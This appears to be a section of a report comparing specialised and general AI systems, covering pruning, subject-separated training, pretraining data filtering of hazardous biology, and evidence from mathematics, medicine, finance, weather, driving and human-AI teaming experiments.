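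If a skill needs broad training, a developer could still train a general model and then remove everything except that skill. That would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. Michaud and colleagues tested this on networks that had learned two unrelated families of parity problems, each with its own composite problem. They tried to keep one composite skill and delete the other by removing the neurons that mattered least to the first, then briefly retraining the network on that skill.

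The two skills were often entangled. Even after the researchers had removed as many neurons as they could without badly damaging the wanted skill, a little retraining partly restored the unwanted one. The degree of entanglement varied a lot between networks that differed only in size or random starting values.

The researchers then separated the skills by training the network on the wanted problem while penalising the strength of each neuron's connections, which pushes those connections towards zero unless the neuron is useful. They could then remove more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and the unwanted skill no longer came back.

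### Pruning and distillation

Pruning removes parts of a trained network. The main alternative is distillation, in which a new, smaller network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as its answers. For a badly written 6, the teacher might assign 90% probability to 6 and most of the rest to 0, which gives the student more information about the shape than the label "6" does.

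Michaud and colleagues first compared the methods on recognising handwritten even digits. The original network had 2,400 hidden neurons and was 98.7% accurate on all ten digits. Each method had to produce a smaller network that was at least 97% accurate on the even ones. Pruning generally needed fewer training examples to reach this accuracy at a given network size than distillation or training a new network from scratch. Only pruning consistently reached it with fewer than 25 neurons, about 1% of the original number.

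They then tried to make a language model that specialised in Python code. For pruning, they started with Llama-3.2-1B, a model from Meta with about a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They removed between 50% and 95% of its neurons, along with many of the channels that carry information between layers, and retrained what was left on Python files. For distillation, the teacher was a related model with eight billion parameters. To reach a given accuracy, the pruned models needed much less Python data than models of the same size trained from scratch, with or without a teacher. The researchers call this finding tentative, partly because they didn't tune the training settings for each model.

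The comparison also starts with a general model that someone else paid to train. That suits a company that can download one for free, but it doesn't support the hope that nobody will need to build general models.

It is doubtful that the pruned models were narrow, because removing neurons at random worked about as well, after retraining, as carefully removing the ones that seemed least relevant to Python. In one comparison, the carefully pruned model had recovered the original's error of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned one was at 1.301. The method had evidently not found a separate set of "Python neurons" to keep. The researchers also didn't test what else the pruned models could do, so these may have been smaller general models with extra training on Python. That would matter to a regulator relying on the model being unable to handle other subjects, though not to a company that just wants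 a cheap coding assistant.

### Training a model to keep subjects apart

Developers can also organise a model by subject while they train it. The internally specialised models that Goldfeder and colleagues cite are "mixtures of experts", which contain many small networks and use only a few of them for each fragment of text. But *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) found that the experts in a standard model of this kind specialise in things such as prepositions and proper names. A text about medicine uses most of the experts, so there is no medical section to extract.

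Wang and colleagues changed training mainly by restricting all the words in a document to the same limited pool of experts. Because most documents stick to one subject, groups of experts came to specialise in subjects such as health or US politics, without anyone labelling the documents. The model had 14 billion parameters and 128 experts in each layer. When the researchers kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy on that subject fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 in a standard model. When they kept only an eighth, it fell by 3 points, compared with 15 in the standard model. The complete model was roughly as good as the standard one, though slightly worse on some tests, such as school mathematics problems (12.0% against 13.9%).

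Much of the entanglement is therefore a result of how developers usually train models, and they could reduce it with few drawbacks. Each small model still came from a large one trained on everything, which fits the idea that broad training has to come first. The scores also measure each group of experts only on its own subject, so a group that scores well might still know a good deal about others.

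*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) used a similar idea to remove a model's knowledge of one subject. The researchers reserved part of a 254-million-parameter model for biology and trained the model on English Wikipedia. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved part, which was switched off while the model learned from articles clearly about other subjects. Deleting the reserved part after training removed more biology knowledge than leaving biology articles out of the training data did, at the same level of general knowledge. The method needed about 6% more computing to reach a given level of general knowledge. It is also less affected by missing labels than filtering is. In a smaller test with English and Spanish stories, unlabelled Spanish text still mostly changed the part reserved for Spanish.

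### Leaving dangerous subjects out

The simplest way to keep a model ignorant of a subject is to filter that subject out of its training data. This produces a general model with a gap in its knowledge rather than a narrow one, but it tests whether one field can be separated from the rest. Bengio and colleagues' proposal for specialists that know nothing about hacking or persuasion depends on that separation being possible.

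For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some on unfiltered data and some on data without documents about hazardous biology. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, and in some versions they then used a small classifier, a program trained to sort texts, to select which of these to remove. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. The researchers tested the models with harmless questions on related biology. Choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the standard multiple-choice questions right, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. In a harder format, where the model evaluated each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance.

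Two studies extended this work. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, and used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, filtered the pretraining data of models that learn from protein sequences much as other language models learn from text.

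| Study | Largest model | Left out | Lost | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | About 8% of documents | Knowledge related to hazardous biology | General knowledge, common sense and reading |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medical words and phrases | Medical knowledge: near chance on two sets of exam questions | Other sciences and humanities, with a slight loss in biology |
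| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins, 0.9% of sequences | 64% of what a larger model gains in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins | 99% of the same gain for other proteins |

In both 2026 studies, filtering worked better on larger models. Rathi and Radford found that their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. They warn that the trend might reverse, because a very capable model could learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. All these models are far smaller than the leading ones, so nobody can yet rule that out.

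These subjects were much easier to separate than the parity problems. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, the models performed about as well as before on the others, which suggests they had learned each family mostly from its own data. The composite parity skill, by contrast, depended on the simple ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as producing toxic language. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering also seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

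Filtering also leaves a model's general abilities intact. A filtered model could still answer a question when O'Brien and colleagues gave it a passage containing the answer. Hacking and persuasion may therefore be harder to filter out than facts about viruses, because they draw on ordinary programming and conversation.

Filters also remove a lot of harmless text. Shilov and colleagues report that O'Brien's classifier catches 98% of the documents it should, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are about hazardous biology. Rathi and Radford call filtering "a blunt instrument" because it targets text about a subject, which isn't always the text that teaches the dangerous ability.

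People who can modify a filtered model and have suitable data can also restore much of what it is missing, although filtering is generally harder to undo than safeguards that developers add after training. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

### How far the parity result extends

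Michaud and colleagues describe their parity task as "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear how strong the same effect is in real tasks. Parity is an extreme case, because on most real tasks a network can find a partial solution that works better than nothing and then improve on it. They also used a simple pruning method, and a better one might separate skills more cleanly.

These experiments do not settle whether a general model's breadth comes from many separate mechanisms, each suited to a particular task, or from a single method that it applies to everything. If the mechanisms are separate, developers should be able to extract the ones they need. If the model relies on a single method, a narrow model as strong as a general one may be much harder to build. The filtering results are consistent with separate mechanisms for factual knowledge, but they provide little evidence about reasoning,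 which the filtered models kept.

Some fields allow training on narrow data. Michaud and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which don't need to learn from a broad collection of text as language models do. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models using only protein sequences, nearly 50 million of them.

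## Comparisons of specialised and general systems

In 2025, Michaud and colleagues observed that the most competent AI systems in any field were general, and that developers who wanted a specialist usually took a general model and trained it further. Self-driving cars and protein predictors are exceptions that learn from narrow data.

"Specialised" can therefore mean several things. AlphaFold learned only from data about proteins. Med-PaLM 2, a medical model that Google announced in 2023, is a general language model with extra training on medical questions. Doctorina, a diagnostic product, is a team of agents that question the patient, draft recommendations and find references. According to *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), all of these agents run on OpenAI's general models. If Doctorina beat a chatbot that used the same models, the advantage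 would come from the software around them.

### Mathematics: from AlphaProof to general models

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two specialised systems together scored 28 out of 42 in 2024, one point short of a gold medal. Neither system could read the questions, so people first had to translate them into a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

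AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem. It combined a language model with the learning algorithm behind AlphaZero. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems into Lean, a formal language for mathematics. AlphaProof then searched for proofs and trained on each one that Lean accepted, which helped it solve harder problems. During the contest, it continued training on variations of the problems it was trying to solve. AlphaGeometry 2, which paired a language model with a fast program for deducing geometrical facts, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. AlphaProof's slowest solution took three days. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

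A year later, a version of Gemini read the problems in ordinary language, wrote its proofs within the contest's time limit and scored 35 points. OpenAI also reported solving five of the six problems. Its researcher Alexander Wei, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, credited general-purpose training and more computation while answering, rather than methods specific to the contest.

These models were less general than they sound. Google DeepMind gave Gemini extra training on theorem proving, a collection of good solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems, according to Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). Ordinary, publicly available models did far worse. None of the three in Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* scored more than 13 points, and a bronze medal required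 19.

By July 2026 that gap had largely closed. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced full marks, which only seven of 666 human contestants achieved, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. An investor who tried the problems on four leading models reported full marks for all of them. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, by Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, also gives prices.

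| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | People translated the problems; up to three days |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think, advanced version | 35 | Ordinary language; contest time limit |
| 2025 | Three publicly available models | 13 or less | Outside researchers' test |
| 2026 | Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's systems | 42 | Fixed time limit |
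| 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 42 | Cline's test; $3.23 |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 41 | Cline's test; $17.20 |
| 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | Cline's test; $0.12 |

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got full marks in the investor's test but no more than 35 in Cline's. A difference of a few points between two models can evidently come from the set-up.

Research is a harder test because nobody knows the answer in advance. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI reasoning model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought an arrangement based on a square grid was close to the best possible. The model found a better one using algebraic number theory, a branch of mathematics that few people would have tried on this kind of geometry problem.

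In The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom explains why people had missed the result. A person would have needed to spend a long time on the problem, assume Erdős was wrong, think of moving the construction into number theory, and know a specialised part of that subject well. Bloom credits the model with great patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. This is some of the best evidence that breadth helps with narrow problems, because a system trained only on geometry would not have known the number theory.

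OpenAI's later results covered many more fields. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes work on coding theory, group theory and lattice cryptography. On 8 September 2026 the company released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In October its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, and disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long certain computations must take. The local smoothing proof also settles in every dimension the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn around. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), OpenAI had a Lean version of each October proof within a day of the original.

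General models have therefore overtaken AlphaProof while keeping its best idea, which was to check proofs in Lean. A language model can make a mistake on any line of a long argument, and Lean, a narrow program, catches such mistakes. But Lean checks only the formal proof. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the formal Navier–Stokes proof does not match the paper that came with it. Hansen thinks the formal version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians who want to understand the solution still have to work out which argument they are reading.

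OpenAI also announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. OpenAI has kept the proof private while five physicists examine it, so it is weaker evidence than the proofs anyone can check with Lean.

### Medicine: contradictory comparisons

Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4% when given five worked examples. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without changing the model. For each question, the method found five similar questions with known answers and showed GPT-4 its own earlier reasoning on them. It then asked the question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and took the most common answer.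 Nearly all the researchers worked at Microsoft, the main investor in GPT-4's developer, OpenAI.

The result showed that a specialist's lead can disappear when someone uses the general model better. However, *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) found that freely available models with extra medical training consistently beat general ones of similar size on questions that required medical reasoning. GPT-4 beat both groups, but scored only 71.3 at identifying disease names in text, compared with 90.0 for the best purpose-built system.

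*HealMed* (2026) tested models on medical questions in several languages. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a medical model, averaged 61%, compared with 47% for Qwen2.5-72B, the general model its developers started from. Claude Sonnet 5, a much newer general model, averaged more than 71%. Specialising greatly improved the older model, but the newer general model still outscored the specialised one.

Doctors now mostly use specialised medical AI in the form of finished products such as OpenEvidence, which searches the medical literature and answers with references. The company says about 40% of US physicians use it. Early comparisons with ChatGPT were small and gave mixed results. In *Evaluating ChatGPT-4o and OpenEvidence for Structural Heart Disease Support*, ChatGPT-4o was 2.5 times as likely to give a fully accurate answer about treatments for one heart valve, but the uncertainty range ran from almost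 no difference to six times as likely. *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* found little overall difference between the general model and the two medical products.

Two larger studies in June 2026 reached opposite conclusions. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared OpenEvidence and a rival product, UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on 500 standard test questions and on 100 based on real queries from physicians. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, saying that the general models had probably seen the standard questions in training and that the researchers had an undisclosed interest because they had wanted to build a competing product. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that Oermann stands by the study and its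 disclosures.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), Feng, Patel and colleagues had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. The questions came from OpenEvidence's users, and each physician judged questions in their own specialty. For each system, the researchers subtracted the share of comparisons it lost from the share it won. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2, and GPT-5.5 −21.

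OpenEvidence ran this survey itself, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. The analysts did not work for the company, and OpenEvidence also won by a smaller margin on questions from an independent test. But GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, which may explain part of its deficit.

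The source of the questions could explain much of the disagreement. The NYU team took its real queries from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, while Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence. Doctors may ask each tool the kind of question it answers well. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Harvard-affiliated research centre, does this deliberately. He told Spichak that OpenEvidence is for simple look-ups, such as a drug dose, and a general model is for a second opinion on a difficult case.

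Medical systems took the top two places out of ten in a more recent test. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,536 items written in Chinese and awarded points for each medically justified part of an answer, but gave zero to any answer with a dangerous error. Baichuan-M4, a Chinese medical model, scored 0.563 out of 1. OpenEvidence scored 0.449, almost the same as the general model Kimi K3 at 0.446. Baichuan-M4 did best when the question was stated clearly, and OpenEvidence did best when the system had to find the problem in a patient's laboratory report. The researchers decline to generalise about medical AI because they tested only two medical systems.

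In medicine, specialisation still has some benefit, mostly from better searching, better references and design for a particular user. None of these studies suggests that a developer could match the leading products without building on a strong language model.

### Finance: an early specialist and its successors

In March 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch on a mixture of financial and general text. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared BloombergGPT's published scores with those of GPT-4 and of small models that earlier researchers had each trained for a single task.

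| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small task-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of news and posts | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Answering questions about reports in a conversation | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

The last row gives the percentage of correct answers. The other scores, also out of 100, penalise both missed items and false alarms. GPT-4 beat the financial model on three of the four tasks, most clearly where the answer required several steps of arithmetic. The small models scored highest on sorting and extraction, where the categories are fixed and labelled examples are available to learn from.

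But the small models did poorly on text unlike their training data. The one that found names scored 82.7 after training on similar financial agreements but only 17.2 after training on general text. A company that changed its documents might have to retrain such a model, whereas GPT-4 needed only new instructions and a few examples.

Newer financial models start from general ones. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025), a paper on a family of multilingual successors to BloombergGPT, argues that general models need adapting to financial language, but concedes that specialised models often become obsolete soon after a new generation of general models comes out.

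Recent tests support the concession. In *BizFinBench.v2* (2026), GPT-5 averaged 61.5% on tasks drawn from real users of financial services, while the best financial model averaged 35.7%. Size explains part of that difference, but Qwen3-32B, a general model as large as the financial one, still scored 5.6 points higher than it. *RealFin* (2026) tested five general models and five financial ones, and found that all the financial models broke down on Chinese accountancy questions that required complex calculation. Extra training on financial text may teach a model the vocabulary without improving its reasoning, and may even make its reasoning worse.

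### Proteins, weather and driving

In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest held every two years, in which entrants were given protein sequences and had to predict shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, which meant its predictions were roughly as accurate as the laboratory measurements. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and with small molecules such as drugs. Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released in 2025, predicts how a drug candidate will fit a protein and estimates how strongly it will bind. Both successors are broader than AlphaFold 2 but are still limited to molecular biology.

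Weather forecasting had specialised systems long before machine learning. Traditional systems divide the atmosphere into boxes and use the laws of physics to calculate how air moves between them. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, instead learned from about four decades of reconstructed weather data. It was more accurate than the leading physical forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip.

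GraphCast had beaten the physical forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which put its own learned system, AIFS, into daily operation in February 2025. The Centre reported that AIFS was up to 20% better than the physical model on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. The Centre still runs the physical model alongside AIFS, because the physical model gives finer detail and helps turn raw observations into the starting point that both forecasts need. Both systems are specialised, and no general model is involved.

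Waymo staff reported in 2025 that the company's cars had travelled 56.7 million miles without a human driver and had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than would be expected of human drivers in the same places. Waymo has an interest in the result, though its crash reports are public.

Developers have begun to use general models as components of self-driving systems. In 2024 Waymo researchers built an experimental driver, EMMA, from Gemini. It took in camera images and wrote out the car's planned path as text. EMMA did well on public tests, but it could handle only a few images at a time, did not use the laser and radar sensors that Waymo's cars rely on, and needed a lot of computing. Waymo has since described a system with two parts. One combines the sensor readings and reacts quickly, while the other, adapted from Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. General knowledge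 is most useful in rare situations because a fleet's training data may not include them.

### Why the leaders differ between fields

| Field | Main data | Time for an answer | How people check it | Stronger systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Text and formal proofs | Hours or days | A program can check formal proofs | General |
| Medical questions | Text and patient records | Seconds or minutes | Experts disagree; outcomes take months | Disputed |
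| Financial analysis | Reports and tables | Minutes | Arithmetic is easy to check, forecasts are not | General |
| Protein structure | Sequences and measured shapes | Minutes or hours | Laboratory measurement | Specialised |
| Weather | Grids of measurements | Minutes | Compare with the weather that follows | Specialised |
| Driving | Cameras, lasers and radar | A fraction of a second | Millions of miles of driving | Specialised |

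A difference in the kind of data best fits the pattern in these comparisons. A general model trained to predict text learns much of what people know about mathematics, medicine and finance because they have written it down. Weather forecasting depends on relationships that nobody has written down, such as how the wind at each height over each part of the Atlantic relates to the wind six hours later.

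A language model could handle weather data as text, but this would take an impractical amount of computation. GraphCast describes the state of the atmosphere with 227 numbers at each of 1,038,240 points, about 236 million numbers in all. It predicts the next state in one pass, and a ten-day forecast takes 40 passes. A language model writing these numbers one at a time would have to produce more than nine billion for the same forecast.

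Tasks that need fast responses also favour smaller, specialised systems. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 60 metres while a model takes two seconds to respond, so Waymo uses a smaller system for quick reactions. A system can take longer over an Olympiad problem or a puzzling hospital case. Cost per use also favours smaller systems when they run constantly, but it matters little when one answer is worth a lot, such as a correct proof of a famous conjecture that costs $1,000.

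Ease of checking doesn't in itself favour specialised or general systems. AlphaProof could learn from millions of attempts because the proof assistant Lean checked them, and weather systems can learn from a forecast as soon as the actual weather is known. General models learn from the same kind of checking. Medical answers are harder to check because the experts who judge them often disagree, which helps to explain why there is still no agreement on which kind of system is better in medicine.

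This account suggests that specialised models should keep their lead longest where the data are numerical and the job runs constantly under a time limit. Their lead should be short where developers of general models can obtain the same text, which fits the history of medical and financial models. Aurora, a Microsoft model from 2025, is an intermediate case because it gains from breadth, but only within its own science. It learned from many kinds of weather and climate data and was then adapted to air pollution, ocean waves and the tracks of tropical storms.

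### General agents that use specialised tools

A general agent that can run AlphaFold does not need to predict protein structures as accurately on its own. It can decide which proteins to examine, send their sequences to AlphaFold, read the results and suggest the next experiment.

ChemCrow, an early system from 2023, connected GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools, including programs for looking up molecules and planning reactions. Its developers used it to plan and carry out the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts. Expert chemists preferred its answers to those of GPT-4 alone, especially on difficult tasks. GPT-4 without the tools was a poor evaluator, giving higher scores to the plain GPT-4 answers, which were fluent but contained more chemical errors.

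Companies now sell this combination. Alongside its general models, OpenAI offers research organisations GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model that works with biological data and specialised tools. A leading developer of general AI evidently sees enough value in one field to make a separate model for it. The product is also hard to classify as specialised or general, since it's a language model with specialist training that passes some of its work to even narrower programs.

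This arrangement keeps specialised systems in use but leaves the important decisions to the agent, which chooses when to call the predictor and what to do with the answer. If the agent mistakes a low-confidence prediction for a firm one, the predictor's accuracy won't prevent the experiment from failing. A scientist could make the same choices with the same tools, so good specialised systems are just as useful to a human–machine team.

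### Small models tuned for one job

Many business tasks are repetitive, such as extracting the total from an invoice or deciding which department should get an email. In 2025 Peter Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia argued that small language models should do most of the work inside AI agents. They defined a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device, which at the time meant fewer than about 10 billion parameters. They said a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They estimated that small models could reliably handle 40% to 70% of the requests that three open-source agents sent to large models.

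The estimates came from people who all worked for Nvidia, which sells the chips that run both large and small models. Nvidia also publishes small models and sells software for tuning them, so it would gain if every company trained its own. The estimates were judgements about what small models could do, made without replacing the large models and measuring the errors. The narrower claim that small models can do well at fixed, repetitive tasks has better support, including Li and colleagues' results on headlines and name-finding.

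Whether tuning a model saves money depends mainly on how much it is used. Suppose a general model costs 1 cent per document and a tuned one costs 0.05 cents, but preparing and testing the tuned model costs $50,000. A company that processes a million documents a month would save $9,500 a month and recover the $50,000 in just over five months. A company that processes 10,000 a month would save $95 a month and need about 44 years.

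Falling prices for general models weaken the financial case for a tuned one. If the general model's price drops to 0.1 cents, the large company saves only $500 a month and needs more than eight years to recover the cost of tuning. A tuned model also has to be retrained when the task changes. Companies may still choose one to keep data on their own machines or to get an answer in milliseconds. Others will send easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large model, but this requires a way to tell them apart.

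### Leaked answers and unequal budgets

A model that has seen a test's answers in training can score well without being able to do the task. This leakage, or contamination, tends to favour general models, because they learn from much of the public internet. Nori and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-4 had memorised the medical questions and found none, but accept that such checks can't rule out memorisation. GPT-4 also did well on licensing questions behind a paywall. Specialised models can have a similar advantage. Google, for example, tuned Med-PaLM 2 on the training portions of some of the same test sets.

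New questions are the best protection against models having seen the answers in training. *MathArena* (2025) describes a project that tests models on mathematics contests as soon as the problems come out. The leading models did better than the top 1% of human participants at some contests but scored below 40% on the 2025 Olympiad, where they had to write proofs. CASP also tests protein predictions on new problems, and weather forecasts can be checked against new weather every day.

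Budgets are harder to equalise. *RiskReason* (2026), a test of reasoning about financial risk, includes both GPT-6 Astra and Fin-o1-8B, a financial model with 8 billion parameters. Astra's size is secret, but it is the flagship model of OpenAI, a leading AI company. Comparing the two can show a buyer which works better, but not whether specialising is a worse strategy, because nobody has spent as much on a financial model as OpenAI spent on Astra. Comparing the equal-sized models in *BizFinBench.v2* is fairer, though their developers may also have spent very different amounts on training.

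Spending at the time of use also matters. In one test of research-level mathematics, the best-performing system solved six or seven of ten problems, and it could consult a "council" of other companies' models when it got stuck. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that some attempts cost almost $1,000 and still gave the wrong answer. A score reported without its cost is a poor guide to what an ordinary user could achieve. The length of an answer can also change a score. When Zhao and colleagues asked two models for more detailed answers to the same medical questions, both scored higher.

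### From test scores to useful work

The same medical test shows that systems can do well on an easy exam and still do poorly at practical work. All ten systems answered between 97.5% and 99.7% of the questions about medical guidelines correctly. Given a real laboratory report, they usually noticed the relevant facts, with an average score of 0.77 out of 1, but they scored only 0.17 for finding and citing the right evidence and 0.16 for recommending what to do. A hospital that chose a system by its exam score would have learned almost nothing about how well it did the tasks on which the systems differed and often failed.

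Even a realistic test measures only a system's answers. A good answer may not help the patient, because the doctor may ignore it, misread it or already know it. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who spoke to Spichak, sees too little evidence to claim that any of these systems, general or specialised, improves patients' health. Finding out requires experiments with doctors who use them.

Waymo's crash record and the European Centre's forecasts come closer to measuring useful work, because each system does its actual job and is judged by real outcomes. Such evidence is easier to collect for a specialised system, which has one job and a known measure of success. A general model has thousands of uses, and a company that wants to know whether it is good at one of them usually has to run its own trial.

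## Experiments on people and AI working together

A human–machine team is a stable alternative to full automation only if the person keeps adding something as the AI improves. Researchers judge teams by two standards. The lower is augmentation, where the team does better than the person alone. The higher is synergy, where the team also does better than the AI alone.

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70% of cases correctly, an AI 90%, and the doctor with the AI's help 80%. The AI helps the doctor, but the AI alone would diagnose more patients correctly. A study that didn't test the AI alone would show only the doctor's improvement from 70% to 80%.

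### What the experiments find on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the most complete analysis of older systems. This meta-analysis pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the team.

Because the experiments used different scales, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary). If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of about 5 points.

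| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for deciding between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something open-ended | +0.19 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

Teams therefore met the lower standard but not the higher one. The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to share, because a person can supply the idea for a picture and the AI can fill in the routine detail. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then chose the final answer.

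Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. One group of researchers used the same set-up for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In identifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the team 90%. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, teams do worst on tasks where AI is better than people, and the number of those tasks grows every year.

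Most of the systems in that analysis were not generative AI. The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better partner alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 excluding outlying experiments. Teams did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job.

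In 2024, when the person was better than the AI, teams outperformed the person, and therefore the better partner, by 0.46. This encouraging result did not clearly recur in the update, where such teams had no such wide margin.

The update also has weaknesses. Only 54 of its 451 experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Peer review takes time, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind those of late 2026. In both analyses, the researchers identified the better partner after seeing the scores, which slightly overstates that partner's ability because part of a winning score is luck. An employer choosing between the two in advance might pick the wrong one.

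### Chess teams since 1998

Chess has a longer record of how human-computer teams perform as the computer improves. In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The programs prevented the tactical mistakes that Kasparov would normally have exploited.

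In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Teams did better than Hydra, one of the strongest chess computers of the time. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers and beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine could matter more than the strength of the player or the program.

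This advantage faded as the programs improved, which Gwern dates to around 2007. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) recounts Kasparov's description of the change. At first people handled strategy while computers handled tactics, but later the human role became "quality control", checking that the computer's moves fitted the overall plan. In modern correspondence chess, where players may use programs and take days over a move, nearly all top-level games end in draws. The person can still choose an opening or decide which positions to analyse further, but can rarely improve on the program's moves.

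It is hard for a person to help a computer at chess, because the computer can see the whole board. A doctor may know things about a patient that the AI doesn't, so working together should help more in medicine.

### Doctors with and without AI

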